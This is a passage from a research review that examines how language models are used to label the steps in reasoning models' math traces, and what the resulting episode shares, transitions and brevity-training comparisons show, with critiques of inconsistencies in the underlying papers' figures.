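| GPT-4o | 0.475 (0.388) | 0.504 (0.537) | 0.577 (0.656) | 0.609 (0.714) |

The guidebook raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on sentences by 8 percentage points, and adding examples raised it by only another half point. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, adding examples to the guidebook made the results worse.

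Guidance improved agreement much more on paragraphs than on sentences. Without it, the models did worse on paragraphs, even though paragraphs have only three possible labels and sentences have seven. An unguided model had no basis for labelling the routine algebra and boxed answer at the end of a check as Verify. The sentence labels are closer to the ordinary meanings of the words, so the guidebook helped less with them. More errors also remained on sentences, where the best model disagreed with people almost a third of the time even with both kinds of help.

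In a second experiment, Li, Zhang and colleagues trained smaller classifiers on 70 percent of the data and tested them on the other 30 percent, about 930 sentences. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, two older and much smaller language models, directly on the labelled sentences. The last three classifiers in the table used embeddings from a Gemini model, which represent each text as a list of numbers.

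| Annotator model | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, with guidebook and examples | 0.805 | 0.764 |
| BERT | 0.732 | 0.671 |
| RoBERTa | 0.730 | 0.670 |
| Support vector machine on embeddings | 0.704 | 0.632 |
| Small neural network on embeddings | 0.684 | 0.613 |
| Nearest neighbours on embeddings | 0.587 | 0.490 |

The two experiments give different results for what appears to be the same setup. GPT-4.1 with the guidebook and examples scored 0.681 on all the data but 0.805 on the test subset. If the subset was part of the same data and nothing else had changed, GPT-4.1 scored about 0.63 on the remaining 70 percent, roughly 18 points lower than on the subset. A random split of sentences would almost never produce such a large gap. A split by whole responses could have put some unusually easy ones in the subset, but the gap would still be surprising.

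Li, Zhang and colleagues do not explain the difference between GPT-4.1's two scores. They may have changed the prompt, the examples or the guidebook between the experiments. BERT's 0.732 is well below one of these scores and above the other, so a researcher deciding whether a small trained classifier could replace GPT-4.1 would need to know which score to expect on new data.

The confusion matrices for GPT-4.1 and BERT also contain a smaller inconsistency. If both models labelled the same test sentences, each human label should have the same total in both matrices, but sentences that people labelled Verify make up 20.3 percent of GPT-4.1's matrix and 18.4 percent of BERT's. The correct labels in BERT's matrix also add up to 72.3 percent, not 73.2 percent. BERT's matrix may therefore come from a different run or a different split of the data.

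GPT-4.1's most common mistake was labelling Analyze sentences as Verify. It made this mistake on 4.8 percent of all the sentences in its matrix, or nearly a fifth of those that people had labelled Analyze. The guidebook may be part of the cause, since it classifies "Wait, 7/4 times 4 is 7" as Analyze. A model that used the ordinary meaning of "verify" would label many such sentences Verify, and each would count as a mistake.

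### Choosing an annotator for ThinkARM

Li, Fan and colleagues gave the annotator model more context, including the whole response and its own earlier labels. Their prompt asked for a short reason before each label. This order is at least convenient, and perhaps deliberate. A language model generates text from left to right, so the reason can influence the label only if it comes first.

Li, Fan and colleagues asked GPT-5 to give reasons for its labels to make them more reliable. Their comparison does not include a prompt without this request, so it is unclear how much it helped. The reasons also let a person checking a doubtful label see which rule GPT-5 claimed to be following. However, as with any explanation a model writes for its own output, the stated reason may not be what determined the label.

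They tested four candidates on the gold set. The last two columns of the table come from adding up the confusion matrices.

| Annotator | Accuracy | Kappa | Sentences labelled Verify | Sentences labelled Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.3% | 0.829 | 16.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86.1% | 0.827 | 11.0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.9% | 0.787 | 16.6% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9% | 0.760 | 18.1% | 3.2% |
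| People | | | 14.7% | 5.7% |

All four were more accurate than any annotator model in the SAT study, although Gemini 2.5 Pro's kappa was slightly below the 0.764 that GPT-4.1 reached there. GPT-4.1's own kappa rose to 0.827 in the ThinkARM study, even though the problems are harder and there is one more label. The extra context may have helped, and the revised guidebook may have too, since it no longer contains the list of difficult sentences with its contradictory rulings. No experiment tests these explanations separately.

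Li, Fan and colleagues chose GPT-5 because its labels agreed best with those of human annotators. It matched the human labels on 18 more sentences than GPT-4.1 did, out of 7,799, and the two models were equally accurate on the non-reasoning responses. The sentences came from only nine problems, so a difference this small could easily reverse on another nine.

### Similar kappas, different mistakes

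GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 have nearly the same kappa but label the text quite differently, as their recall shows. Recall is the percentage of sentences with a given human label that the model labelled the same way.

| Label | GPT-5 recall | GPT-4.1 recall | Share, people | Share, GPT-5 | Share, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 89.6% | 94.8% | 3.7% | 3.8% | 4.2% |
| Analyze | 73.3% | 86.6% | 18.0% | 14.3% | 20.0% |
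| Plan | 75.5% | 87.9% | 9.9% | 8.2% | 11.4% |
| Implement | 95.3% | 91.8% | 34.2% | 38.2% | 34.2% |
| Explore | 90.8% | 78.6% | 8.4% | 8.7% | 7.2% |
| Verify | 86.8% | 68.1% | 14.7% | 16.0% | 11.0% |
| Monitor | 72.4% | 91.9% | 5.7% | 5.0% | 6.7% |
| Answer | 97.4% | 93.5% | 5.3% | 5.9% | 5.3% |

GPT-4.1 assigned the Verify label less often than people did. It missed 366 of the 1,148 sentences that people had labelled Verify, most often by labelling them Analyze, but 91 percent of the Verify labels it assigned matched the human labels. GPT-5 missed only 152 of those sentences, but it also assigned Verify to 253 sentences that people had labelled something else, so 80 percent of its Verify labels matched the human labels.

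These differences would have changed the study's results. If Li, Fan and colleagues had chosen GPT-4.1, whose unrounded kappa is only about 0.001 lower, they would have found about a third fewer Verify sentences in the gold set.

The position is reversed for Analyze and Implement. GPT-5 labelled 225 Analyze sentences as Implement and made the opposite mistake only 15 times. GPT-4.1 made the two mistakes 101 and 102 times, so they almost cancelled out in the totals. The imbalance in GPT-5's errors suggests that it drew the line in a different place from the human annotators, since difficulty with the boundary alone would be expected to cause errors in both directions. It probably treated almost any sentence with a calculation as Implement. That is a defensible reading of the ThinkARM guidebook, and the human annotators may have been more willing to accept a little calculation within an analysis.

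Across all eight labels, GPT-4.1's totals are slightly closer to the human totals than GPT-5's are. Matching the human totals would require changing at least 390 of GPT-4.1's labels and 482 of GPT-5's. GPT-5 is slightly better at labelling individual sentences, but a researcher who mainly wanted to know how much of the text is analysis and how much is calculation would have good reason to prefer GPT-4.1.

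### What the errors mean for comparing models

GPT-5's labelling errors bias its overall percentages. In the gold set, it overstated Implement by 4 percentage points and understated Analyze by 3.7. The ThinkARM study measures episode shares in tokens rather than sentences, so the bias there could be larger or smaller, depending on how long the mislabelled sentences are.

A comparison between two models should be more reliable, because GPT-5 labelled both and some of the bias will cancel. If people would label 5 percent of one model's sentences Verify and 15 percent of another's, either GPT-5 or GPT-4.1 would almost certainly still find a much higher share in the second. Differences of one or two percentage points are less reliable, because the four candidate annotators' Verify totals on the same sentences range from 11.0 to 18.1 percent. That range is probably wider than many differences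 between models.

The bias cancels fully only if GPT-5 makes the same mistakes at the same rate on every model's writing. The difference in accuracy between reasoning and non-reasoning responses suggests that it doesn't. A model's style could also affect accuracy within each group. GPT-5 labelled as Implement 89 sentences that the human annotators had labelled Verify, and these are probably checks written as plain calculations. GPT-5 would then mislabel more of the Verify sentences from a model that usually checks its work without saying so than from one that writes "Let me double-check" each time.

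The two studies together suggest caution about correcting the shares with the confusion matrix, which would mean estimating how many sentences of each kind GPT-5 tends to miss. On the SAT responses, GPT-4.1 used the Verify label too often, giving it to 28.4 percent of sentences while people gave it to 20.3 percent. On the olympiad responses, it used the label too rarely. The guidebook, the prompt and the problems had all changed in between, and a correction estimated from the first collection would have made the results on the second worse.

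Transitions are less reliable than shares because both labels have to be right. If GPT-5's errors were independent between neighbouring sentences, it would label both sentences of a pair correctly about 75 percent of the time. For a step from Explore to Monitor, the figure would be 66 percent (0.908 × 0.724), so about a third of these steps would be missing from the data, and some false ones would appear elsewhere. These are rough estimates, since the errors are probably not independent. GPT-5 has its earlier labels as context when it labels later sentences. Monitor is rare and has GPT-5's lowest recall, so any result that depends on steps into or out of it is less certain than the overall kappa suggests.

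Using several annotator models would make the labels depend less on one model's tendencies. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) uses this method with a different set of labels. Three small models (Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B) labelled every sentence independently, and a majority vote decided the label. Kappa among the three was 0.72. Most disagreements were about whether a sentence that admits an error is a correction or a change of strategy.

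The annotators agreed more closely on which problems produced more of each behaviour, with an average rank correlation of 0.85. This is encouraging for studies that compare totals, but rank correlation doesn't show whether one annotator consistently finds more of a behaviour than another. If GPT-4.1 found a third fewer Verify sentences than GPT-5 in every response, the two would still rank the responses in the same order by that count.

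A vote also cannot correct a mistake that most of the annotators share. In the ThinkARM test, each of the four candidate models chose Implement for at least 100 sentences that the human annotators had labelled Analyze. More human labels, ideally from two people per response, are needed to tell whether the models or the original annotators applied the guidebook correctly.

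## Episode shares, timelines and transitions across models

Once every sentence in a response has a label, researchers can measure how much of the text each label covers, where it appears and which labels tend to follow it. The choice of unit and the length of the response can greatly change the results.

### From a string of labels to numbers

The invented solution to the rectangle problem has nine sentences, with these labels:

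Read, Analyze, Plan, Implement, Explore, Implement, Monitor, Verify, Answer

Implement occurs twice and every other label once. Implement therefore has 22 percent of the sentences, and each of the others has 11 percent.

Nine sentences give eight transitions:

1. Read → Analyze
2. Analyze → Plan
3. Plan → Implement
4. Implement → Explore
5. Explore → Implement
6. Implement → Monitor
7. Monitor → Verify
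8. Verify → Answer

A transition matrix arranges these counts in a grid, with a row for the current label and a column for the next one. Dividing each row by its total gives the probability of each next label. One of the two Implement sentences is followed by Explore and the other by Monitor, so the Implement row has 50 percent in each of those columns. The Plan row has 100 percent under Implement, but only because the solution contains just one Plan sentence.

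Counting sentences gives "Wait." as much weight as a line with four multiplications. In their main results, Li, Fan and colleagues instead weight each sentence by its length in tokens, so a label's share is the fraction of the response's tokens that are in sentences with that label. The table shows how this changes the shares for the rectangle solution, using words and symbols as a rough substitute for tokens.

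| Label | Share of sentences | Words and symbols | Share of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 11% | 16 | 18% |
| Analyze | 11% | 12 | 13% |
| Plan | 11% | 6 | 7% |
| Implement | 22% | 26 | 29% |
| Explore | 11% | 11 | 12% |
| Verify | 11% | 14 | 15% |
| Monitor | 11% | 1 | 1% |
| Answer | 11% | 5 | 5% |

Monitor accounts for 11 percent of sentences but only 1 percent of tokens, because its only sentence is one word long. Both figures are correct, but a reader who compares a share of sentences in one table with a share of tokens in another will see a difference that comes entirely from the units.

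### Transitions in the SAT study

Li, Zhang and colleagues built a transition matrix from the human labels for DeepSeek-R1's 38 responses. The 3,087 sentences give 3,049 transitions, since the last sentence of each response has no sentence after it. They published the matrix as a grid of shaded squares without numbers. Apart from the diagonal, where a label follows itself, the darkest squares are Read to Analyze, Plan to Implement and Explore to Analyze.

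The episodes follow a sensible order. The model restates a question before drawing inferences from it, announces a step before carrying it out, and suggests an idea before considering its implications.

The guidebook's definitions make some of these transitions likely, though. A Plan sentence by definition announces what comes next, so a calculation will often follow. The Explore label covers only the tentative suggestion, so a trace will usually leave Explore after one sentence, most often for Analyze or Implement.

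Analyze is also a common label. People gave it to about 26 percent of the sentences in the subset that Li, Zhang and colleagues used to test annotator models, so even if the labels were shuffled at random, Analyze would still follow about a quarter of the Read sentences. Identifying unusually frequent transitions requires comparing each square with the overall frequency of the next label. The shaded grid doesn't allow this comparison, but anyone could make it using the labels that Li, Zhang and colleagues released.

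The matrix describes one model on moderately difficult questions. Only a comparison between models can show whether these transitions are typical of reasoning models or would appear in any step-by-step solution.

### Shares in reasoning and non-reasoning models

The cleanest comparison in the ThinkARM study uses a single model, Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode off and on. With the mode on, Implement's share of tokens fell from 65.8 to 36.9 percent, while Explore rose from 1.0 to 11.6 percent and Verify from 3.4 to 10.5 percent.

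The other models that Li, Fan and colleagues could observe in full differ in the same direction, but by varying amounts.

| Model | Implement | Explore | Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning, with open traces** | | | |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.4% | 9.2% | 10.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 34.4% | 13.2% | 11.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 36.5% | 12.2% | 12.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 36.5% | 10.9% | 10.7% |
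| QwQ-32B | 35.7% | 14.0% | 11.1% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 37.5% | 11.6% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 36.9% | 11.6% | 10.5% |
| **Non-reasoning** | | | |
| GPT-4o | 40.8% | 2.6% | 4.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 45.6% | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.2% | 1.0% | 4.5% |
| Phi-4 | 64.1% | 0.2% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 65.8% | 1.0% | 3.4% |

Every reasoning model has higher Explore and Verify shares than any of the other models. The lowest Explore share among the reasoning models is more than three times the highest among the others, and their lowest Verify share is nearly twice the others' highest. These gaps are too large to come from GPT-5's labelling errors.

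Implement is a less reliable way to tell the groups apart. Only three of the five non-reasoning models devote most of their responses to execution, although Li, Fan and colleagues describe this as true of non-reasoning models generally. GPT-4o's 40.8 percent is closer to DeepSeek-R1's 36.4 percent than to Phi-4's 64.1 percent. GPT-4o also spent 22.7 percent of its tokens on Analyze and 13.0 percent on Plan, compared with 15.7 and 6.7 percent for Phi-4. Some non-reasoning models evidently explain and announce their steps at length, while others go straight to the algebra. The seven reasoning models are much more alike, with Implement shares between 34 and 38 percent.

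A smaller share of calculation does not mean less calculation. DeepSeek-R1's responses averaged 3,363 Implement tokens, twelve times GPT-4o's 281. Its traces contain more text under every label, but some kinds of text grew much more than others:

| | GPT-4o, tokens per response | DeepSeek-R1, tokens per response | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 89 | 524 | 6 |
| Implement | 281 | 3,363 | 12 |
| Analyze | 156 | 2,844 | 18 |
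| Verify | 33 | 940 | 28 |
| Explore | 18 | 852 | 47 |

The published percentages match each label's average token count divided by the model's average response length. This suggests that Li, Fan and colleagues pooled all of a model's tokens, which would give longer responses more weight. A model's longest responses are probably to the problems that were hardest for it, so the shares in a typical response may be somewhat different.

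### Do distilled models inherit the pattern?

The three R1-Distill models have episode shares close to one another's and to DeepSeek-R1's, even though the largest has about 20 times as many parameters as the smallest. Li, Fan and colleagues conclude that distillation can transfer the structure of a model's reasoning as well as its answers.

The comparison with unrelated models weakens this conclusion. One measure of the distance between two models is the percentage of one model's tokens that would need a different label for its eight shares to match the other's. By this measure, the distilled models are 6.2 to 7.2 points from DeepSeek-R1. Phi-4-Reasoning is 5.0 points away and Qwen3-32B with reasoning on is 5.8, although neither is among DeepSeek-R1's distilled versions.

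Analyze accounts for 30.8 percent of DeepSeek-R1's tokens, compared with 25.2 to 26.9 percent for the three models distilled from it. All three use Explore more than DeepSeek-R1 does, and the smallest uses it most.

Distillation gave these models the general profile of a reasoning model. But differences of one or two percentage points could come from the annotator, and the episode shares alone give no evidence that the distilled models picked up anything specific to DeepSeek-R1.

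### Closed models and newer models

The table of shares above leaves out Gemini 2.5 Flash, o1-mini and o3-mini because Li, Fan and colleagues could label only these models' visible answers. Polished answers usually omit abandoned ideas and repeated checks, so low Explore or Verify shares in them are not evidence about the hidden reasoning.

The reasoning summaries that some companies publish don't solve the problem, because a summary shortens some parts more than others and so changes the episode shares. *TRACES* (2026) explains its choice of open models by noting that o3 and Claude 3.7 provide summaries, which can bias comparisons with models whose full traces are available.

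The seven open reasoning models all date from 2025, and later studies do not yet provide comparable shares for their successors. The closest is *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues, 2026), which covers Gemma-4-E2B, Qwen3-4B, Nemotron-Nano-8B and gpt-oss-20b. It reports how shares changed after training, but not the shares themselves. Hosseini and colleagues trained a BERT classifier on 102,000 of the sentences GPT-5 had labelled for ThinkARM, then used it to label responses to problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. The classifier's agreement with GPT-5's labels, measured by kappa, was 0.754.

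They also observe that Gemma-4-E2B writes "Wait" only about four times per trace on average, compared with more than 20 times for the other three models, which suggests that monitoring language still differs a lot between models. Since "Wait" is a standard cue for Monitor, Gemma-4-E2B could have a low Monitor share just because it uses fewer interjections.

Research on newer models has also moved beyond mathematics. *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding* (2026) labels 3,376 traces from R1-0528 (an updated DeepSeek-R1) and R1-Qwen3-8B (a smaller relative) on four programming tasks, including debugging and translating code. The annotation records the order of the reasoning actions, so it could support a similar analysis of transitions. But its percentages could not simply be added to the ThinkARM table because the categories are different.

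### Where each label falls in a response

Two responses can have the same episode shares but arrange the episodes differently. For example, checking may follow each step in one response but come only at the end in another. To capture this arrangement, Li, Fan and colleagues cut each response into 25 equal bins by token position. For a response of 9,250 tokens, DeepSeek-R1's average, each bin holds 370 tokens.

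They then counted each label's tokens in each bin and divided by that label's total in the same response. If a response contains 1,000 Verify tokens and 80 of them are in the last bin, the value for Verify in that bin is 8 percent. Each label's values add up to 100 percent across the 25 bins, so a label spread evenly through the response would have 4 percent in each bin.

The curves for reasoning models follow a broad pattern:

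| Part of the response | What happens |
|---|---|
| Early | Read falls sharply after the opening. Analyze and Plan decline more slowly, and Explore is also concentrated near the start. |
| Middle | Implement reaches its peak. |
| Late | Verify has been rising throughout and continues to rise. Monitor, which is high at the start and lower in the middle, rises again. Answer stays near zero for most of the response and then jumps. |

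Li, Fan and colleagues call this the "cognitive heartbeat" of machine reasoning. The slow decline of Analyze is probably the most informative part, because it suggests that the models start calculating before they finish understanding the problem. The jump in Answer is less surprising, given the models' training.

Each curve is divided by its label's own total, so it shows where the label falls but not how much of it there is. A label with 40 tokens and one with 4,000 can have identical curves. For example, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 940 Verify tokens per response. If Verify peaked in the last bin with 8 percent of those tokens, twice the even rate, it would still fill only about 75 of the bin's 370 tokens, or one-fifth.

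Normalisation also gives equal weight to every response that contains a label, however rarely the label occurs in it. If "Wait." is the only Monitor sentence in a response, the bin containing it gets 100 percent of Monitor for that response. The curve for a rare label therefore depends partly on responses that hardly use it.

The high start for Monitor may simply reflect how these models open their traces. In an example from Li, Fan and colleagues, the model introduces the problem with "Okay, so" and soon writes that it needs to think about how to approach it. Such opening remarks are probably more a habit of style than a reaction to difficulty.

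The curves are averages, and an average can have a shape that no single response shares. If each response contained one long burst of checking, and these bursts came late more often than early, the average Verify curve would still rise steadily. Plotting a sample of single responses, as Schoenfeld did for his students, would show whether checking increases gradually within a response or comes in bursts.

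The label sequence includes the final response, which usually restates the solution in a tidy form. This restatement may also account for some of the pattern at the end of the curve, particularly in shorter responses, where it takes up more of the last few bins.

### Patterns that distinguish reasoning traces

Li, Fan and colleagues also looked for short label sequences that occur in one group of responses and not in another. They wrote each response as a string with one letter per label and searched for patterns such as Explore → Monitor or Explore → Analyze → Explore. They ranked the patterns by mutual information, which measures how much knowing whether a response contains a pattern helps to identify the group it came from:

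I(X;G) = Σ p(x,g) × log [ p(x,g) / (p(x) × p(g)) ]

Here x is 1 if the response contains the pattern at least once and 0 otherwise, and g is the group. The sum covers every combination of x and g. The fraction compares how often a combination occurs with how often it would occur if the pattern and the group were unrelated.

Take an invented case with 100 reasoning traces and 100 short responses. A pattern occurs in 90 of the traces and 30 of the short responses, so it is present in 60 percent of the texts overall. With natural logarithms, the calculation is:

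| Combination | Actual probability | Probability if unrelated | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present, reasoning trace | 0.45 | 0.30 | +0.182 |
| Present, short response | 0.15 | 0.30 | −0.104 |
| Absent, reasoning trace | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.069 |
| Absent, short response | 0.35 | 0.20 | +0.196 |

The total is 0.205. A pattern that was equally common in both groups would score 0, and one that occurred in every trace but no short response would score 0.693. Mutual information doesn't show which group a pattern is more common in, so Li, Fan and colleagues used conditional probabilities to assign each pattern to a group.

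Transitions between episodes were ranked in two comparisons, one between the reasoning part of a model's output and its final answer section, and the other between reasoning traces and the responses of non-reasoning models. Explore → Monitor ranked first in both, with scores of 0.286 and 0.251. Monitor → Explore ranked third in the comparison with final answers and second in the comparison with non-reasoning models. Verify → Explore also ranked near the top in the comparison with final answers.

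Li, Fan and colleagues interpret these patterns as feedback loops, in which a model suggests an idea, pauses, and returns to exploring, or checks something and then looks for another approach. They describe the alternation as frequent. But a pattern counts as present in a reasoning trace even if it occurs only once, so a high score means only that many traces contain it.

These patterns may rank highly simply because they contain Explore, whichever episode comes before or after it. All 20 published patterns, ten for each comparison, include it. Phi-4's responses average three Explore tokens, less than one normal sentence, so most of them presumably have no Explore sentence and therefore none of these patterns. Explore → Plan and Explore → Implement, which are ordinary forward steps, also rank fourth and sixth in the comparison with final answers. Li, Fan and colleagues do not give the score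 for Explore alone, which would show how much the second label adds.

None of the patterns has the same label twice in a row, although consecutive sentences often share a label. Li, Fan and colleagues may have merged such runs before searching for patterns. If they did, Explore → Analyze → Explore could describe two ideas separated by either one or forty sentences of analysis.

### The effect of length

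Longer texts are also more likely to contain any given pattern, such as Explore → Monitor. The seven open reasoning models averaged about 10,400 tokens per response, compared with 690 for GPT-4o and 1,115 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

This effect alone can produce scores as high as the published ones. If every sentence in both groups has the same 1 in 100 chance of starting a certain pattern, a response with 50 sentences has about a 39 percent chance of containing it. A trace with 500 sentences has about a 99 percent chance. With groups of equal size, the mutual information is 0.26, which is higher than any score in the comparison between reasoning and non-reasoning models.

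The comparison with final answers controls for the model and the problem but not for length, because the final answer section is usually much shorter than the trace before it.

Longer responses only partly explain why reasoning models produce more Explore text. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 47 times as many Explore tokens as GPT-4o, but its responses were only 13 times as long, so Explore made up about 3.6 times as large a share of its text. Turning on reasoning in Qwen3-32B raised its Explore share nearly twelvefold. Patterns that involve Explore would therefore probably still be more common in reasoning traces if all the texts were the same length.

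It remains unclear whether the loops are a separate finding. Researchers could count each pattern per 100 transitions, or compare 50-sentence windows from the long traces with the short responses. They could also measure how often Monitor follows an Explore sentence in each group. If the percentages were similar, reasoning models would explore more than other models but be about as likely to monitor after exploring. GPT-5's errors on Monitor would still make the answer uncertain.

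### Easier problems

The responses to the 50 grade-school problems from GSM8K help show whether the results depend on very hard problems. The table gives the figures Li, Fan and colleagues report for five of the labels.

| Model | Read | Implement | Explore | Verify | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.8% | 29.7% | 6.9% | 8.2% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 6.5% | 16.5% | 3.5% | 55.9% | 4.2% |
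| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.8% | 55.6% | 0% | 1.3% | 14.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 21.9% | 37.7% | 0% | 0% | 13.4% |

These are almost certainly shares of sentences, although the caption calls them shares of tokens. All eight of Gemini 2.0 Flash's percentages correspond to whole-number counts out of 520, and those for Qwen3-32B with reasoning off correspond to whole-number counts out of 515. Over 50 problems, that is about ten units per response, which is reasonable for a word-problem solution counted in sentences but too short for one counted in tokens.

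This affects the comparison with the olympiad problems, where the main figures are shares of tokens. Li, Fan and colleagues note that all four models gave more of their responses to Read and Answer on the easier problems. Some of that increase may come from the change of unit, and much of the rest comes from response length. Gemini 2.0 Flash's 76 Answer sentences average about one and a half per problem, which is a large share of a ten-sentence response but would be a tiny share of a long trace.

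Explore is absent from the non-reasoning responses regardless of the unit, because neither model wrote any Explore sentences. The two groups therefore differ on Explore in both sets of problems. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote seven Verify sentences and Qwen3-32B wrote none.

The contrast in Verify depends on the reasoning model. With reasoning on, more than half of Qwen3-32B's output was checking, far too much for the change of unit to explain. Li, Fan and colleagues suggest that the model checks proportionally more when the calculations are easy. However, DeepSeek-R1 solved the same easy problems with a Verify share of 8.2 percent, slightly below its Verify share of tokens on the olympiad problems. Heavy checking of easy work therefore looks specific to Qwen3-32B rather than general to reasoning models.

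The study does not report how often these checks changed an answer. If they almost never did, they would be a clear case of overthinking.

### Mathematical domains

Li, Fan and colleagues also averaged the olympiad results by field of mathematics.

| Domain | Implement | Explore | Verify | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 32.3% | 11.8% | 13.0% | 5.1% |
| Applied mathematics | 28.5% | 12.1% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
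| Calculus | 35.6% | 10.6% | 12.9% | 5.1% |
| Discrete mathematics | 28.3% | 11.7% | 14.0% | 8.5% |
| Geometry | 30.4% | 9.7% | 19.6% | 5.1% |
| Number theory | 35.3% | 10.4% | 13.5% | 4.9% |
| Precalculus | 28.0% | 11.8% | 16.3% | 5.3% |

Analyze and Implement are the two largest labels in every domain. Calculus and number theory have the most calculation, and geometry has the most checking. Li, Fan and colleagues say the similarities across domains show that the heartbeat pattern does not come from averaging over different kinds of problem. But the table gives only each label's total share, not its position in the response. Two domains could have the same totals even if checking came at the start of responses in one and at the end in the other. Testing the claim would require a separate timeline for each domain.

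The Monitor figures are also inconsistent with the main results. In the main table no model averages above 3.0 percent, while every domain average here is at least 4.9 percent. No overall average could fit both ranges if the tables measured the same thing on the same responses.

The most likely explanation is again a difference in units, because the caption refers to tokens but the figures look like shares of sentences. People labelled 5.7 percent of the sentences in the ThinkARM gold set as Monitor, and about 6 percent in the SAT test subset. Sentences in the full collection average roughly 20 tokens. If 5 or 6 percent of them were Monitor sentences and made up just under 2 percent of the tokens, they would average six or seven tokens each, about the length of "Hmm, let me think."

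The Verify figures support this explanation. Six of the seven domain averages are above 12.0 percent, the highest Verify token share of any model with an open trace, but they are consistent with the 14.7 percent of gold-set sentences that people labelled Verify. The high Explore figures suggest that the averages also depend mainly on reasoning models, either because Li, Fan and colleagues left out other models or because the longest responses contribute most of the sentences.

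Counting sentences does not explain why applied mathematics reaches 13.0 percent when most domains are near 5 percent. Some of the seven domains may have only a few of the 100 problems, in which case one or two very long traces full of short interjections could raise the average considerably. Applied problems might also prompt more hesitation, perhaps because their wording is harder to interpret. The sentence labels Hosseini and colleagues used for training cover all 15 models, so a researcher could check by counting the Monitor sentences in each response.

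## What changes when models are trained to reason more briefly

Every token in a trace takes time and computation to generate, and longer responses need more memory. Many of these tokens may be unnecessary. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *ThinkPrune* that R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B averaged 5,560 tokens per response on MATH500, a set of competition problems. They think an ordinary model could solve many such problems in fewer than 1,000. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) mentions repeated re-checking as one possible cause of overlong traces.

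Several groups have therefore trained models to write less. Li, Fan and colleagues used episode labels to identify what kind of text three of these models had dropped.

### Three ways to reward brevity

All three methods apply further reinforcement learning to a reasoning model and reward correct answers. They differ in how length affects the reward.

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a model to follow a length request in the prompt. The first version, L1-Exact, had this reward:

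reward = correctness − 0.0003 × |requested length − actual length|

Correctness counts as 1 or 0, so a correct response that misses the requested length by 1,000 tokens in either direction scores 0.7. In the second version, L1-Max, the requested length is an upper limit. A correct response exactly at the limit scores 0.5, and a shorter one scores higher.

In ThinkPrune, Hou and colleagues cut off each training response at a fixed token limit and gave a reward of 1 only if the remaining text contained the correct final answer. In one version, they lowered the limit in stages, from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000. The limit applied only during training, and the R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B model trained this way still averaged 5,631 tokens on difficult problems from the AIME competition.

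*Think Dense, Not Long* describes Daman Arora and Andrea Zanette's method as ranking sampled solutions by correctness and normalised length. The method sets no single limit on length. It is meant to use less computation on easier problems while leaving room for long traces on hard ones.

### What the three models cut

Li, Fan and colleagues compared the three models with R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on their olympiad problems. The table shows the average number of tokens per response, with the change from the original model in brackets.

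| Label | Original | L1 | ThinkPrune | Arora and Zanette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 414 | 227 (−45%) | 263 (−36%) | 272 (−34%) |
| Analyze | 2,666 | 447 (−83%) | 841 (−68%) | 1,505 (−44%) |
| Plan | 416 | 147 (−65%) | 209 (−50%) | 249 (−40%) |
| Implement | 3,404 | 829 (−76%) | 1,597 (−53%) | 1,960 (−42%) |
| Explore | 1,309 | 369 (−72%) | 436 (−67%) | 465 (−64%) |
| Verify | 1,131 | 170 (−85%) | 339 (−70%) | 528 (−53%) |
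| Monitor | 182 | 40 (−78%) | 73 (−60%) | 87 (−52%) |
| Answer | 376 | 208 (−45%) | 297 (−21%) | 246 (−35%) |
| **Total** | **9,897** | **2,437 (−75%)** | **4,054 (−59%)** | **5,312 (−46%)** |

L1 cut checking and analysis proportionally more than it cut the response as a whole. Verify fell from 11.4 to 7.0 percent of the text, and Analyze from 26.9 to 18.3 percent. ThinkPrune had a similar but smaller effect.

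Arora and Zanette's model stayed closer to the original, with Verify at 9.9 percent and Analyze at 28.3 percent. But its Explore share fell from 13.2 to 8.8 percent, a drop as large as the one in L1's Verify share. Li, Fan and colleagues do not discuss the drop in Explore.

ThinkPrune's Implement share rose from 34.4 to 39.4 percent, but L1's barely changed, from 34.4 to 34.0 percent, so their statement that both moved towards a more "*Implement*-heavy allocation" is true only of ThinkPrune. The shares that grew in L1 were Read (4.2 to 9.3 percent), Answer (3.8 to 8.5 percent), Explore (13.2 to 15.1 percent) and Plan (4.2 to 6.0 percent).

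Read and Answer probably grew as shares of the text because they are hard to shorten. The problem statement stays the same length however brief the model is, and every response needs an answer. Implement makes up 37 percent of L1's text, or 41 percent if these two labels are excluded, so the description fits the middle of the response better than the whole.

Hou and colleagues did their own labelling before and after pruning, and it partly supports the ThinkPrune results. They had GPT-4o divide responses to MATH500 problems into phases such as "understanding the problem". After pruning, smaller shares of the steps went to reassessing the solution and exploring alternatives, and a larger share went to computing. The share for applying known theorems also rose, but the Schoenfeld guidebooks would class much of that as Analyze, which fell in the ThinkARM data. The final-answer phase shrank,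 whereas the Answer share grew in the ThinkARM data. The two groups used different problems and units, so these differences are hard to interpret.

Hou and colleagues also found that phrases signalling hesitation or self-correction became much rarer per 1,000 tokens, and phrases signalling checking became slightly rarer. GPT-5 may label a check as Implement when no such phrase introduces it, so some of the fall in Verify could come from dropped phrases rather than fewer checks.

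### Which patterns disappeared

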